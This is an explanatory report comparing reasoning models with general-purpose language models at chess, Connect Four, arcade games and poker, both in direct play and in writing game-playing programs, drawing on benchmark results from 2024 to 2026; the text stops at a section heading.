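# Do reasoning models beat general-purpose language models at strategy games and at writing programs that play them?

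## What is being compared and how it is measured

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train a base model to continue text from an enormous collection, then train it further to follow instructions. Since OpenAI launched its model o1 in September 2024, many developers have added a phase, usually of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model that has had this added training. This report calls language models without it *general-purpose models*, though many studies call them "non-reasoning".

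Researchers have tested computers on strategy games since the 1950s, because the rules are exact and every game ends in a result that nobody has to judge. A language model can choose each move itself (*direct play*) or write a program that plays without further help from the model (a *written program*). Long reasoning might help with both, but an advantage in one does not guarantee an advantage in the other.

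### How a reasoning model comes about

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained both DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model released in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, from the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3-Base. It has published unusually full details of both. A general-purpose model and a reasoning model that share a base form a *matched pair*.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the training. They began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which they trained from the base by trial and reward alone. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A rule-based checker compared the final answer with the known one in mathematics, or ran the code against test cases in programming. A further reward went to answers that kept the reasoning and the final answer in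 their marked places. Nobody scored the reasoning itself. The algorithm then rated each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the question provides no training signal.

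During this training, R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, with more checking and more second attempts, although the training did not reward length. The answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the main set had about 600,000 examples with reasoning and 200,000 without.

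R1 writes more before it answers a question, but its network does not change as it does so. In their paper's supplement, the DeepSeek-AI team (2025) report that R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of competition mathematics problems, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. R1 solved 61.8% of the set. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrote 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7%. Extra text alone does not explain the gap. On AIME, taking the majority answer of 64 GPT-4o attempts raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A model can correct earlier steps within a long chain of reasoning, which is not possible across separate attempts.

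R1's gains over V3 were uneven. On the programming-contest site Codeforces, V3 was rated 1,134 and R1 2,029. Their scores were much closer on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, at 42.0% and 49.2%. V3 was slightly better at following exact instructions, with 86.1% against R1's 83.3%. These differences matter for game-playing programs, which need a good algorithm but also have to run and fit the interface they are given. Guo and colleagues say the gain in software engineering was small because checking such work is slow, which kept them from applying much reinforcement learning to it. Their rule-based rewards covered mathematics, programming and logic, so skill at a board game would have to carry over from those.

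### From two kinds of model to one setting

By late 2026, the difference between reasoning and general-purpose models had largely become a difference in how much a single model reasons. Most leading models now offer a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. OpenAI lists seven values across its models, from "none" to "max". Support for "none" varies by model. According to Microsoft's developer documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 did not accept it, while GPT-5.1 used it by default. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept it either.

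Anthropic's models also differ in whether users can turn reasoning off. According to *Effort*, Anthropic's guide to the setting, reasoning is always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and users choose among five effort levels. They can turn it off on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the two highest levels. The hosting company Tinfoil lists two models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, as always reasoning. So for several leading models, nobody outside the company can compare performance with and without reasoning.

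Anthropic calls an effort level a behavioural signal. It does not set a fixed number of tokens, and at any level the model writes less on easy requests than on hard ones. The setting affects visible text and tool use as well as reasoning. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that, in the company's programming product, the model reads more files and verifies more of its work at higher effort. Effort therefore mostly affects reasoning when a model picks a move without tools, but it may also change how often a model tests a program that it writes and can run.

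### One game, two tasks

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The game has about 4.5 trillion legal positions but at most seven legal moves per turn. If the opponent holds the bottom cells of columns 1, 2 and 3, column 4 is empty, and the player to move cannot win at once, that player has to take column 4 or lose.

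In direct play, ordinary code connects the model to the game. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code the *harness* in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness sends the model a prompt with the rules and the current grid, usually as text. The model returns an answer, which should contain a column number. The harness extracts the number, drops the disc, gets the opponent's move and calls the model again, making up to 21 calls in a full game.

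A model can lose for reasons other than bad strategy. It may misread the grid and miss the three discs, or name a column that is already full. It may count columns from one where the harness counts from zero, so a correct "4" lands in the fifth column. OpenAI also warns that a reasoning model can use up its token limit before producing any visible answer. The experimenter must then decide whether to ask again or score a loss, and that decision affects the result.

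When a model writes a program, it is not shown a position. *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026), a system for tournaments between model-written programs, gives the model the rules, the format of positions and moves, and the outline of a Python class to fill in. The finished program takes a position and a list of legal moves and returns one move. To avoid losing from the position above, it needs code that tries an opposing disc in each open column and checks for four in a line. A better program looks further ahead. There are at most 2,401 sequences of four moves and about 5.8 million of eight, and a computer can check them all without skipping or repeating any.

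The program may fail to start, crash when a column is full or exceed its time limit, which was 45 seconds per move in ProxyWar. Peng and colleagues test each program before the tournament and send the error messages back to the model for up to three repairs. A program can also run without errors and still play badly, and it repeats its mistakes. A model playing directly may misread the grid and lose one game, but code that numbers the rows upside down will miss the same threat in every game.

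Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PUZZLEPLEX*, tested models on both tasks with the same set of puzzles and games, calling direct play "instruction-based" and program writing "code-based". Writing a program takes only one answer from the model, so they could sample 32 programs per puzzle and report both the average and the best score. Keeping the highest-scoring of *n* answers is called *best-of-n*. The best score shows what a model can produce when someone can test all the candidates, but it is a poor guide to a typical attempt.

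A model that plays a game directly has to work out future moves in the text it generates. If it writes a program to play instead, the computer can calculate those moves, and the model's reasoning goes into choosing and coding the method.

### What different games demand

Connect Four and chess are *full-information games*, meaning that every player sees the whole state. Neither involves chance, so they mainly test lookahead, which is working out a move's consequences assuming the opponent will reply well.

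Games of chance also require the player to estimate odds and weigh outcomes by them. In the sliding puzzle 2048, the player sees the whole board, but a new tile appears at random after each move, so the same move from the same position can lead to different results. A move that gains 10 points with probability 0.6 and loses 5 with probability 0.4 is worth 4 points on average, but it may still be the wrong choice for a player who needs 10.

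Poker is a *hidden-information game*, in which players hold private information. Each player must infer from the betting which cards the opponents are likely to hold. Opponents do the same, so a player who bets only on strong hands soon reveals when their hand is strong, and good play includes some bluffing. The shuffled deck also adds chance. Code that searches forward from a known position works well in Connect Four but needs substantial changes for poker, because the program does not know the opponents' cards.

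### Win rates and ratings

The simplest measure is the *win rate*, the share of games won, often with a draw counted as half a win. It depends on the opponents and is unreliable over few games. Long and colleagues had each pair of models play each other ten times on every two-player puzzle at each difficulty level, with each model moving first once from each of five starting positions. For two equally strong models, the win rate over ten games has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

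Programs need little compute to play, and each model in ProxyWar took part in more than 10,000 matches. But each model wrote only five programs per game, so the results measure precisely how well those five play and are a much less precise guide to how well the model's next program would play.

A *rating* is a number, estimated from results, that predicts who beats whom. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives player A an expected score against player B of

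E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, or about three points from every four games. After a game, each rating moves in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score. If the largest possible change is 32 points, this favourite gains about 8 for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

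TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft, describes each player's skill by a mean and a standard deviation, which shrinks as results come in. Peng and colleagues rank programs by the mean minus three standard deviations, so a program scores lower when its skill is less certain. A program with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 27, while one with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 23, although its estimated skill is higher.

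Ratings in both systems depend on the pool of opponents. Elo uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone changes no prediction, and a rating of 1,500 in one study need not indicate the same strength as 1,500 in another. A single number per player also cannot represent a cycle, in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each wins 80% of those games and all pairs play equally often, the three get equal ratings, and Elo predicts even contests although every matchup is lopsided. Removing C from the pool would then put A ahead of B, even though neither program had changed. In a pool full of players that make illegal moves, a high rating may show little more than a grasp of the rules.

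### Isolating the effect of reasoning

The weakest design is to group models by their makers' labels and compare the groups' averages, because a gap could come from differences other than reasoning. Reasoning models tend to be newer, as they are in ProxyWar's groups, and newer models are better at most things. Reasoning models may also be larger, and their training data may contain more code or more discussion of the games in the test. Their answers also cost more, since providers bill for reasoning tokens. For the price of one long answer, a user might get several short ones and keep the best.

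A matched pair removes much of this, but not all of it. V3 and R1 share a base and a size, but *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an R1-series model, to pass on its habits of verification and reflection. Because the "non-reasoning" model had already learned from a reasoning model, comparing V3 with R1 probably understates what reasoning training adds. The models in a pair can also differ in date. ProxyWar, for example, tested a March 2025 update of V3 against a May 2025 update of R1.

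The strongest design compares one model with itself at different reasoning levels. This keeps age, size and training data fixed, though the amount of computation, and therefore the price, still varies. The comparison has to stay within one model because the same level can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. Anthropic cautions, for example, that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of reasoning as on Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5.5 also defaults to "medium", while most other Claude models default to "high", so researchers who keep the default settings may compare unequal levels without noticing.

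Turning a reasoning model's setting up and down measures what the written steps contribute at answer time, but not what reasoning training contributes. A model set to "none" has still had that training, and it may play better or worse than a model that never had any. To measure the effect of the training, researchers still need matched pairs.

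## Models choosing moves in games with full information

General-purpose language models released between 2023 and early 2025 almost never won a game of chess against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models each play 30 games as Black against this opponent. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the 29 general-purpose models won 0.7%. The reasoning models had 24.4% of their games end because they failed to follow the instructions of the software running the games, compared with 71.9% for the general-purpose models. The reasoning models may therefore have won more often because they chose better moves, or just because they made fewer errors in stating them.

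### Chess against a random player

For every move, the harness opened a new conversation with no record of earlier moves. The model could view the board, list the legal moves or make a move. A model lost the game if it gave three invalid replies to one request or went through ten exchanges without moving. Games that reached 100 moves counted as draws.

Results varied widely among the reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at medium effort, while DeepSeek-R1 won 23% and o3-mini at low effort won 10%. The best general-purpose models mostly drew. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games and lost the other.

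The averages also depend on how Kolasani and colleagues counted models. They treated each effort setting as a separate model, so the 15 reasoning entries cover only nine models, and ten of the 15 come from OpenAI. They left out another 35 models that failed to finish a single game. At least four of those were reasoning models, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Counting these four would lower the reasoning average from 45% to about 36%, and counting the rest would lower the general-purpose average to about 0.3%, so the gap would still be very large.

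### Illegal moves and weak moves

Kolasani and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate a player's winning chances before and after each move, and counted a drop of at least 30 percentage points as a blunder. GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves and found Stockfish's best move on 4.1%. OpenAI released the reasoning model o4-mini in the same week. At low effort, it blundered on 11.2% of its moves and found the best move on 10.8%. At medium effort, it blundered on 4.2% and found the best move on 19.5%. These figures cover only moves that the harness accepted, so formatting errors cannot explain the difference. But they come from just two models, and GPT-4.1 mini was not among the stronger general-purpose ones.

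The game results cover more models and show the same pattern. Kolasani and colleagues also report longer runs of games for many models, and the counts below are calculated from their percentages. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the matched pair described earlier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without reasoning.

| Model | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost by checkmate | Lost by instruction failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
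| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 42 | 2 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 37 | 9 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 44 | 0 | 41 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-4.5, a large general-purpose model, never broke the rules of the harness, but it won no games and lost three by checkmate to an opponent that did not play to win. Nearly all its draws came from reaching the 100-move limit. GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5-Max had similar records. These models could keep a game going with legal moves but could not force checkmate.

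R1, by contrast, failed to follow instructions in more than half its games, but it won seven of the 13 it finished and lost none. With draws counted as half a win, R1 scored 32%, below GPT-4.5's 47%, although R1 was clearly better at winning. V3 finished too few games to show how well it plays chess.

Kolasani and colleagues then tried to fix the instruction-following failures. At each step, they collected one proposal from R1 and two from GPT-4.1 mini, and had a general-purpose model from the GPT-4.1 family combine them into one valid command. Every game then finished, and R1's score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%. The same arrangement raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, from 41.9% to 78.9%. General-purpose models filling all the roles also finished every game but won none. So reasoning models choose better moves, but poor instruction-following hides part of that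 advantage in some of them.

The harness caused some of the losses. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves in the prompt and made a move the only available command, o4-mini's score at low effort rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. They made this change only for reasoning models, so it is unclear how much the command format lowered the general-purpose models' scores.

The prompt told the models to respond with an action. GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5-Max wrote about six tokens per move, barely more than the command itself, while R1 wrote about 4,600. Much of the gap in results may therefore come from working through a position in writing before moving, which a general-purpose model can also do if the prompt asks for it.

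### Stronger opponents

A random player might make the difference look larger than it is, because it does not defend. A model that can plan a simple checkmate wins nearly every game against it, while a slightly weaker model that cannot draws nearly every game. Counting a draw as half a win already narrows the gap in *LLM CHESS* to about 60% against 13%.

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had o1 invent 1,000 two-player games and write the code for each. They then trained an opponent for every game by having it play against itself. The opponent chose its moves with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that plays out many games from the current position and favours moves that often lead to a win. After removing games that crashed, never ended or had no demonstrably beatable opponent, they had 126 left, a collection they call gg-bench.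 In one of these games, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. They may not claim a square next to a claimed one, and the first player with no legal move loses.

At each turn, the model saw the rules, the current state and a numbered list of the valid moves. If it chose something else, the harness asked again. Each model played 30 games of every type. The four general-purpose models won between 7.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 9.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) of their games. The three reasoning models won 31.1% (o3-mini), 32.5% (R1) and 36.3% (o1). The 95% confidence intervals of the two groups are far apart. Verma and colleagues also found that invalid moves caused few of GPT-4o's failures, and that most were losses to the trained player.

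Reasoning models therefore still do better against opponents that try to win, though their average win rate falls from about 65 times that of the general-purpose models to about four times. However, the general-purpose models again replied with only a number. The model o1, which invented the games, also scored highest, although R1, from another company, did nearly as well. Some of the games involve chance or simultaneous choices, so not all of them are full-information games.

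The near-zero win rate against a random player in *LLM CHESS* does not hold for every general-purpose model. In *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, beat a random chess player in all 16 games. This is the version of Alibaba's model without extended reasoning, but the prompt listed the legal moves and asked every model to evaluate a few promising ones before answering. The smaller Qwen3-32B won five of its 16 games and drew the rest. Model size, a later release date and the request to evaluate moves may all have helped, but the test does not separate their effects.

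### How strong the better models are

Beating a random player is weak evidence of strength, so Kolasani and colleagues matched several reasoning models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill. Its lowest level corresponds to a Chess.com rating of about 250, and each further level adds about 125 points. The best model, o3 at low effort, reached an estimated 758, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com user and 2,839 for Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player. Counting draws as half a win, o3 scored 72% against level 5 but only 3% against level 10. Weaker reasoning models struggled even at level 1, where o3-mini at low effort scored 11%. No general-purpose model took part, so these ratings don't show how far ahead the reasoning models were.

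*BotzoneBench* covers newer models and more games. Botzone is an online platform where game-playing programs compete for rank. For each game, Li and colleagues chose programs of increasing strength. Level 0 moves at random, and each higher level usually beats the one below it in 70% to 90% of matches. A model moved up a level if it won at least half of its decided matches. In board games, it played 32 matches at each level above 0, moving first in half of them.

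Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model from late 2025, was the strongest of the five leading models in most games. In Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, it won 19 of 32 games against programs that outrank about 37% of all ranked Gomoku programs on Botzone, but only four against programs that outrank about 72%. In Reversi, it beat programs that outrank about 34% of the field but won only 12 of 32 games against programs in the middle of it. In Ataxx, a game of capturing territory by copying or jumping pieces, it got no further than programs that outrank only a third. These results put Gemini 3 Pro nearer the lower middle in board games, although Li and colleagues describe the best models as comparable to "mid-to-high-tier" game programs.

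Chess was harder still. All five leading models beat the random player in at least 15 of 16 games, but four of them lost all 32 games against the first graded program. The fifth, GPT-5.2, won three, drew 28 and lost one, which was enough to advance, but it lost all 32 games at the next level. Botzone has few ranked chess programs and they differ greatly in strength, so a model can be much weaker than the first one without being hopeless at chess.

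These results do not isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Instruct reached the same level as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Gomoku and Ataxx, but this is weak evidence that reasoning adds little, because Li and colleagues ran every model at its default settings. Those settings may turn reasoning off in GPT-5.2, as they do in GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues also left out the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B because its long answers often exceeded the limit of 300 seconds per move.

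### Arcade games and puzzles

Video games on a grid test navigation as well as planning. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) converted 118 such games into text. Each prompt shows the screen as a grid of characters, states the rules in English and gives the player's position, but leaves out earlier moves. GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model, won about 10% of its runs, and on 477 of the 540 levels it never won.

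The team then chose six games and ran nine models on them, with five runs on each of five levels. Four of the five general-purpose models won less than 3% of their runs on average across the six games. The fifth, the chat version of DeepSeek 3.2, won 10%, while the reasoning version won about 39%. The table gives win rates for both DeepSeek versions, the best model, and olets, a search program that won an international competition for this kind of game.

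| Game | DeepSeek 3.2, chat | DeepSeek 3.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash | olets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 0% | 28% | 80% | 100% |
| Escape | 24% | 60% | 96% | 68% |
| Zelda | 36% | 64% | 76% | 76% |
| Sokoban, generated levels | 0% | 56% | 68% | 24% |
| Sokoban, human-designed levels | 0% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |

Gemini 3 Flash and olets both average 54%, but they succeed at different games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck permanently. The human-designed levels require longer plans, and early mistakes do more harm in them. Six of the nine models never solved one of these levels. No model of either kind won a run of Boulderdash, which has a large map, fast enemies and boulders that can trap the player.

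Many of the failures were basic. Models misread rows and columns, or treated distant objects as neighbours. Some kept walking into a wall between them and a key. In lost runs, models spent an average of 137 consecutive steps bumping into walls, compared with 14 in runs they won. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, averaged only 15%. When the player's character picked up a key, the character's symbol changed, and Gemini sometimes took the new symbol for an unrelated object and responded as though the character had vanished.

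### Errors in applying the rules

To choose a move by lookahead, a player must work out which moves are legal and what position each leads to. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested these abilities separately from strategy. It used 35 games written in a formal logic language, in which a position is a set of facts and the rules state which facts hold next. For example, a rule might state that a square becomes empty if a player moves a piece from it. The models had to produce complete sets of facts or moves, which an exact simulator checked.

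Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a fully correct next position in 95.6% of cases, but a complete and correct list of legal moves in only 83.9%. In chess, the figures were 85% and 15%, though its lists overlapped heavily with the correct ones. A model with an incomplete list can still choose a legal move, but it may never consider the best one. The harnesses in gg-bench and *BotzoneBench* avoid this problem by supplying the legal moves.

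Errors also build up over several moves. If each of five steps were correct with probability 0.956, independently of the others, the final position would be right about 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right 73.4% of the time, and 65.3% when it also had to choose the five moves itself. Llama 3.3 70B, the only general-purpose model of the four, was right 31.3% of the time on a single step and 13.3% on five. Its lower scores fit the pattern in the other studies, though it is also older and probably smaller than Gemini.

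Świechowski and colleagues found several recurring errors in the Gemini models. In a trading game, the models applied a common-sense restriction that the formal rules did not include. In small versions of checkers, they carried over facts that no rule preserved. They proposed diagonal moves in a game that allowed only horizontal and vertical ones. They also sometimes misplaced brackets, which made an otherwise correct answer unreadable. In the first three cases, the models were partly following how such games usually work instead of the rules they were given.

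Renaming the symbols tested this more directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate over five steps was 73.4% with meaningful names, 64.3% with random strings of characters, 58.3% with generic labels such as "term1", and 52.3% with ordinary but irrelevant words such as "chair". Gemini could therefore apply rules without meaningful names, though such names helped. GPT-OSS 120B, a reasoning model from OpenAI with downloadable weights, depended on the names much more, and its success rate fell from 38.9% to 8.3% with generic labels.

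### Small games with known best moves

By 2026, leading models rarely made illegal moves in simple games, but they still played some of these games badly. In August 2026, Rada and Lisý tested nine reasoning models on tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four with their test system PlyBench (*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*). They set reasoning effort to high wherever the provider allowed it. A computer can work out every best move in tic-tac-toe and Nim, so they could count errors move by move in those two games.

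In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles, and in this version whoever takes the last stone loses. The best move follows from a formula that uses the pile sizes written in binary, one under another. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move is losing, except when only piles of one stone remain. The starting piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 001, 011, 101 and 111 in binary, and their columns have two, two and four ones, so the second player can always win. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 won all 50 games in which they moved second against a perfect opponent.

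Tic-tac-toe has no such formula, but it has far fewer positions than Connect Four. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors and drew all 100 games against a perfect opponent. GPT-5.4 chose a best move 98.1% of the time and lost four games. GLM-5.2 chose one 95.7% of the time and lost nine, no better than the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The weakest model, GPT-5 nano, made errors on 12% of its moves.

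The three leading models did far worse at Connect Four. Each beat a random player in all ten games, then lost all ten to a Monte Carlo tree search program that ran 5,000 simulations per move. They made about ten moves on average before losing, and GLM-5.2 only about six. They moved first in half the games, and the first player can always win with perfect play. With only ten games per model, a true win rate of up to 28% would be compatible with losing all ten. These models also predate the GPT-6 series. Still, the search program was not perfect, and a model that could look ahead reliably should have won at least some games.

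One possible explanation is that the models rely on imperfect memories of well-known games. To test this, Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe. A harder version adds 5 to every number and sets the target at 30. In another, the game is a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

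If faulty recall caused the errors, play should get worse when a model no longer recognises the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its reasoning summaries for the harder number version, although a model can recognise a game without naming it. It still chose a best move 99.1% of the time, more often than in the ordinary game. GPT-5.4 also played slightly better in all the number and story versions than in the original. Rada and Lisý conclude that the errors come mainly from reasoning about the current position. The evidence is less clear for smaller models. On the river story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell to 70.3% and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 fell from 94.9% to 72.1%, but a confusing description could explain these drops as easily as failed recall.

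More reasoning reduced errors in ordinary tic-tac-toe. GPT-5 mini chose a best move 75.8% of the time at low reasoning effort and 92.2% at high effort, and GPT-5 nano rose from 73.1% to 88.0%. At high effort, GPT-5 nano wrote more than 7,000 tokens per move.

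## Models choosing moves in games with chance and hidden information

Reasoning models also outperform general-purpose models in most games with chance and hidden information, but less consistently than in full-information games, and luck makes their lead harder to measure. Playing these games well can require being unpredictable, because a predictable poker player reveals information about their cards, whereas a chess or Connect Four player who has found the best move can play it every time.

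### Why good play is often random

Suppose Alice and Bob each put one chip into a pot. Both know that Bob holds the queen. Alice gets the king or the jack with equal probability, and only she sees which. She may check or bet one more chip. If she checks, the player with the higher card wins the pot. If she bets, Bob may fold and give up the pot, or call by adding one chip, and then the player with the higher card wins.

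Alice should always bet with the king. If she never bets with the jack, Bob can safely fold to every bet, so she wins one chip with the king, loses one with the jack and breaks even on average. If she always bets with the jack, Bob calls every time, so she wins two chips with the king, loses two with the jack and again breaks even.

Now suppose she bluffs with one jack in three. In six typical deals she bets all three kings and one of the three jacks. If Bob calls all four bets, he loses an extra chip three times and gains three chips once, which leaves him exactly where folding would have. Alice then earns a third of a chip per deal on average, whatever Bob does. In general, for a pot P and a bet s, she should bluff with the jack with probability

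b = s / (P + s)

so larger bets call for more bluffing. Bob has to mix too. If he calls two bets in three, Alice cannot gain by bluffing more or less often. Such a pair of strategies, in which neither player can gain by changing alone, is a *Nash equilibrium*.

Careful deduction alone does not produce this behaviour. If Alice holds the jack and Bob calls at the right rate, betting and checking earn her the same on average, so neither is the better move. Bluffing one time in three leaves Bob no way to exploit her, but that rule applies across all the hands in which she holds the jack, and she has to follow it unpredictably. A written program can call a random-number generator, but a model that reasons to the same answer each time will always bluff or never bluff.

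Some opponents don't expose this failure. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses to one who notices the habit and switches to paper.

### The models of 2024

In GTBench (2024), Duan and colleagues had language models play ten games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, the dice game Pig, a very small form of poker and a negotiation. The models failed at games without chance or hidden information but were competitive in games of chance. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), prompting them to reason step by step did not always help, while training on code helped a lot.

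Later work revised both findings. Reasoning models now win some full-information games that general-purpose models almost never won. Whether a model was "competitive" depended on the game and the opponent, since luck lets a weak player win often in a game like Pig. GPT-4, a leading general-purpose model of the time, later lost chips at poker more than twice as fast as a player who folds every hand.

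### Poker against a near-optimal program

That result comes from *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), in which Provost, Ilenic and colleagues tested models at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each hold two private cards and share up to five public ones, and they may bet any amount up to all their chips. The models played GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates a Nash equilibrium. It had earlier beaten Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Strong professionals win about five big blinds per 100 hands.

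Each model played 5,000 hands without tools. The prompt gave the cards, the chips and the betting so far, and the model had to reply with an action and a reason of one or two sentences.

Provost and colleagues used a method called AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on the results. When a card appears, AIVAT estimates how much more it helped the player than the average card would have, and subtracts that amount from the player's result. It does the same for the opponent's random choices, and it averages over the hands the opponent might have held. The corrections average out to zero, so they don't change either player's expected result. They cut the standard deviation to about a third, so a tenth of the hands gives the same precision.

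Adjusting for luck turned a win for GPT-5.4 at extra-high reasoning effort into a loss. The model won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over the opponent's possible hands reduces this to 5.5. Subtracting another 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for favourable choices by the opponent leaves an adjusted loss of 17.8.

| Player | Reasoning effort | Actual result per 100 hands | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error |
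|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | extra high | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | extra high | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 | high | −22.2 | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not stated | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not stated | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not stated | −44.7 | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not stated | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not stated | −24.7 | −39.2 | 4.9 |
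| Kimi K2.5 | not stated | −53.2 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | −54.9 | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4 | high | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | −58.7 | −60.9 | 7.6 |
| Folding every hand | | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | none | −159.1 | −107.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | general-purpose | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | not stated | −190.2 | −189.7 | 15.3 |

The two GPT-5.4 rows give the clearest evidence because they compare one model with itself. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 big blinds per 100 hands without reasoning and 17.8 with extra-high reasoning effort, a gap of about five standard errors. Provost and colleagues print two different error margins for some models, one about twice the other, but doubling both margins here would still leave a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's losses were within the margin of error of those from folding every hand.

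Reasoning alone was not enough, though, since Grok 4 at high effort also did no better than folding. It is unclear how much reasoning the best results needed. The difference between the results of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 at extra-high effort is within the margin of error, but Claude finished its 5,000 hands in 14 hours, about as fast as GPT-4, while GPT-5.3 took 446 hours.

Even the best models made elementary mistakes. GPT-5.3 at extra-high effort misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. It also re-raised before the first public cards only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others, so an observant opponent could tell that a re-raise meant a very strong hand. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it does not exploit this. The loss rates count moves that lose money against near-perfect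 play, but they leave out most of what a player loses by being predictable. The models could do considerably worse against an opponent who adapted.

A test on fixed decisions separates the two kinds of model less clearly. In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju gave seven models 11,000 hold'em situations and counted how often they chose the action recommended by a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play. GPT-5 mini at medium effort agreed with the solver 59.9% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning agreed 59.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, agreed 49.1% of the time, below the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B at 51.5%. Agreement is a crude measure because it counts a slightly inferior call and a disastrous one as equal errors, and because a single recommended action cannot represent a situation in which the best play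 is to choose randomly among several actions.

### Good reasons, bad actions

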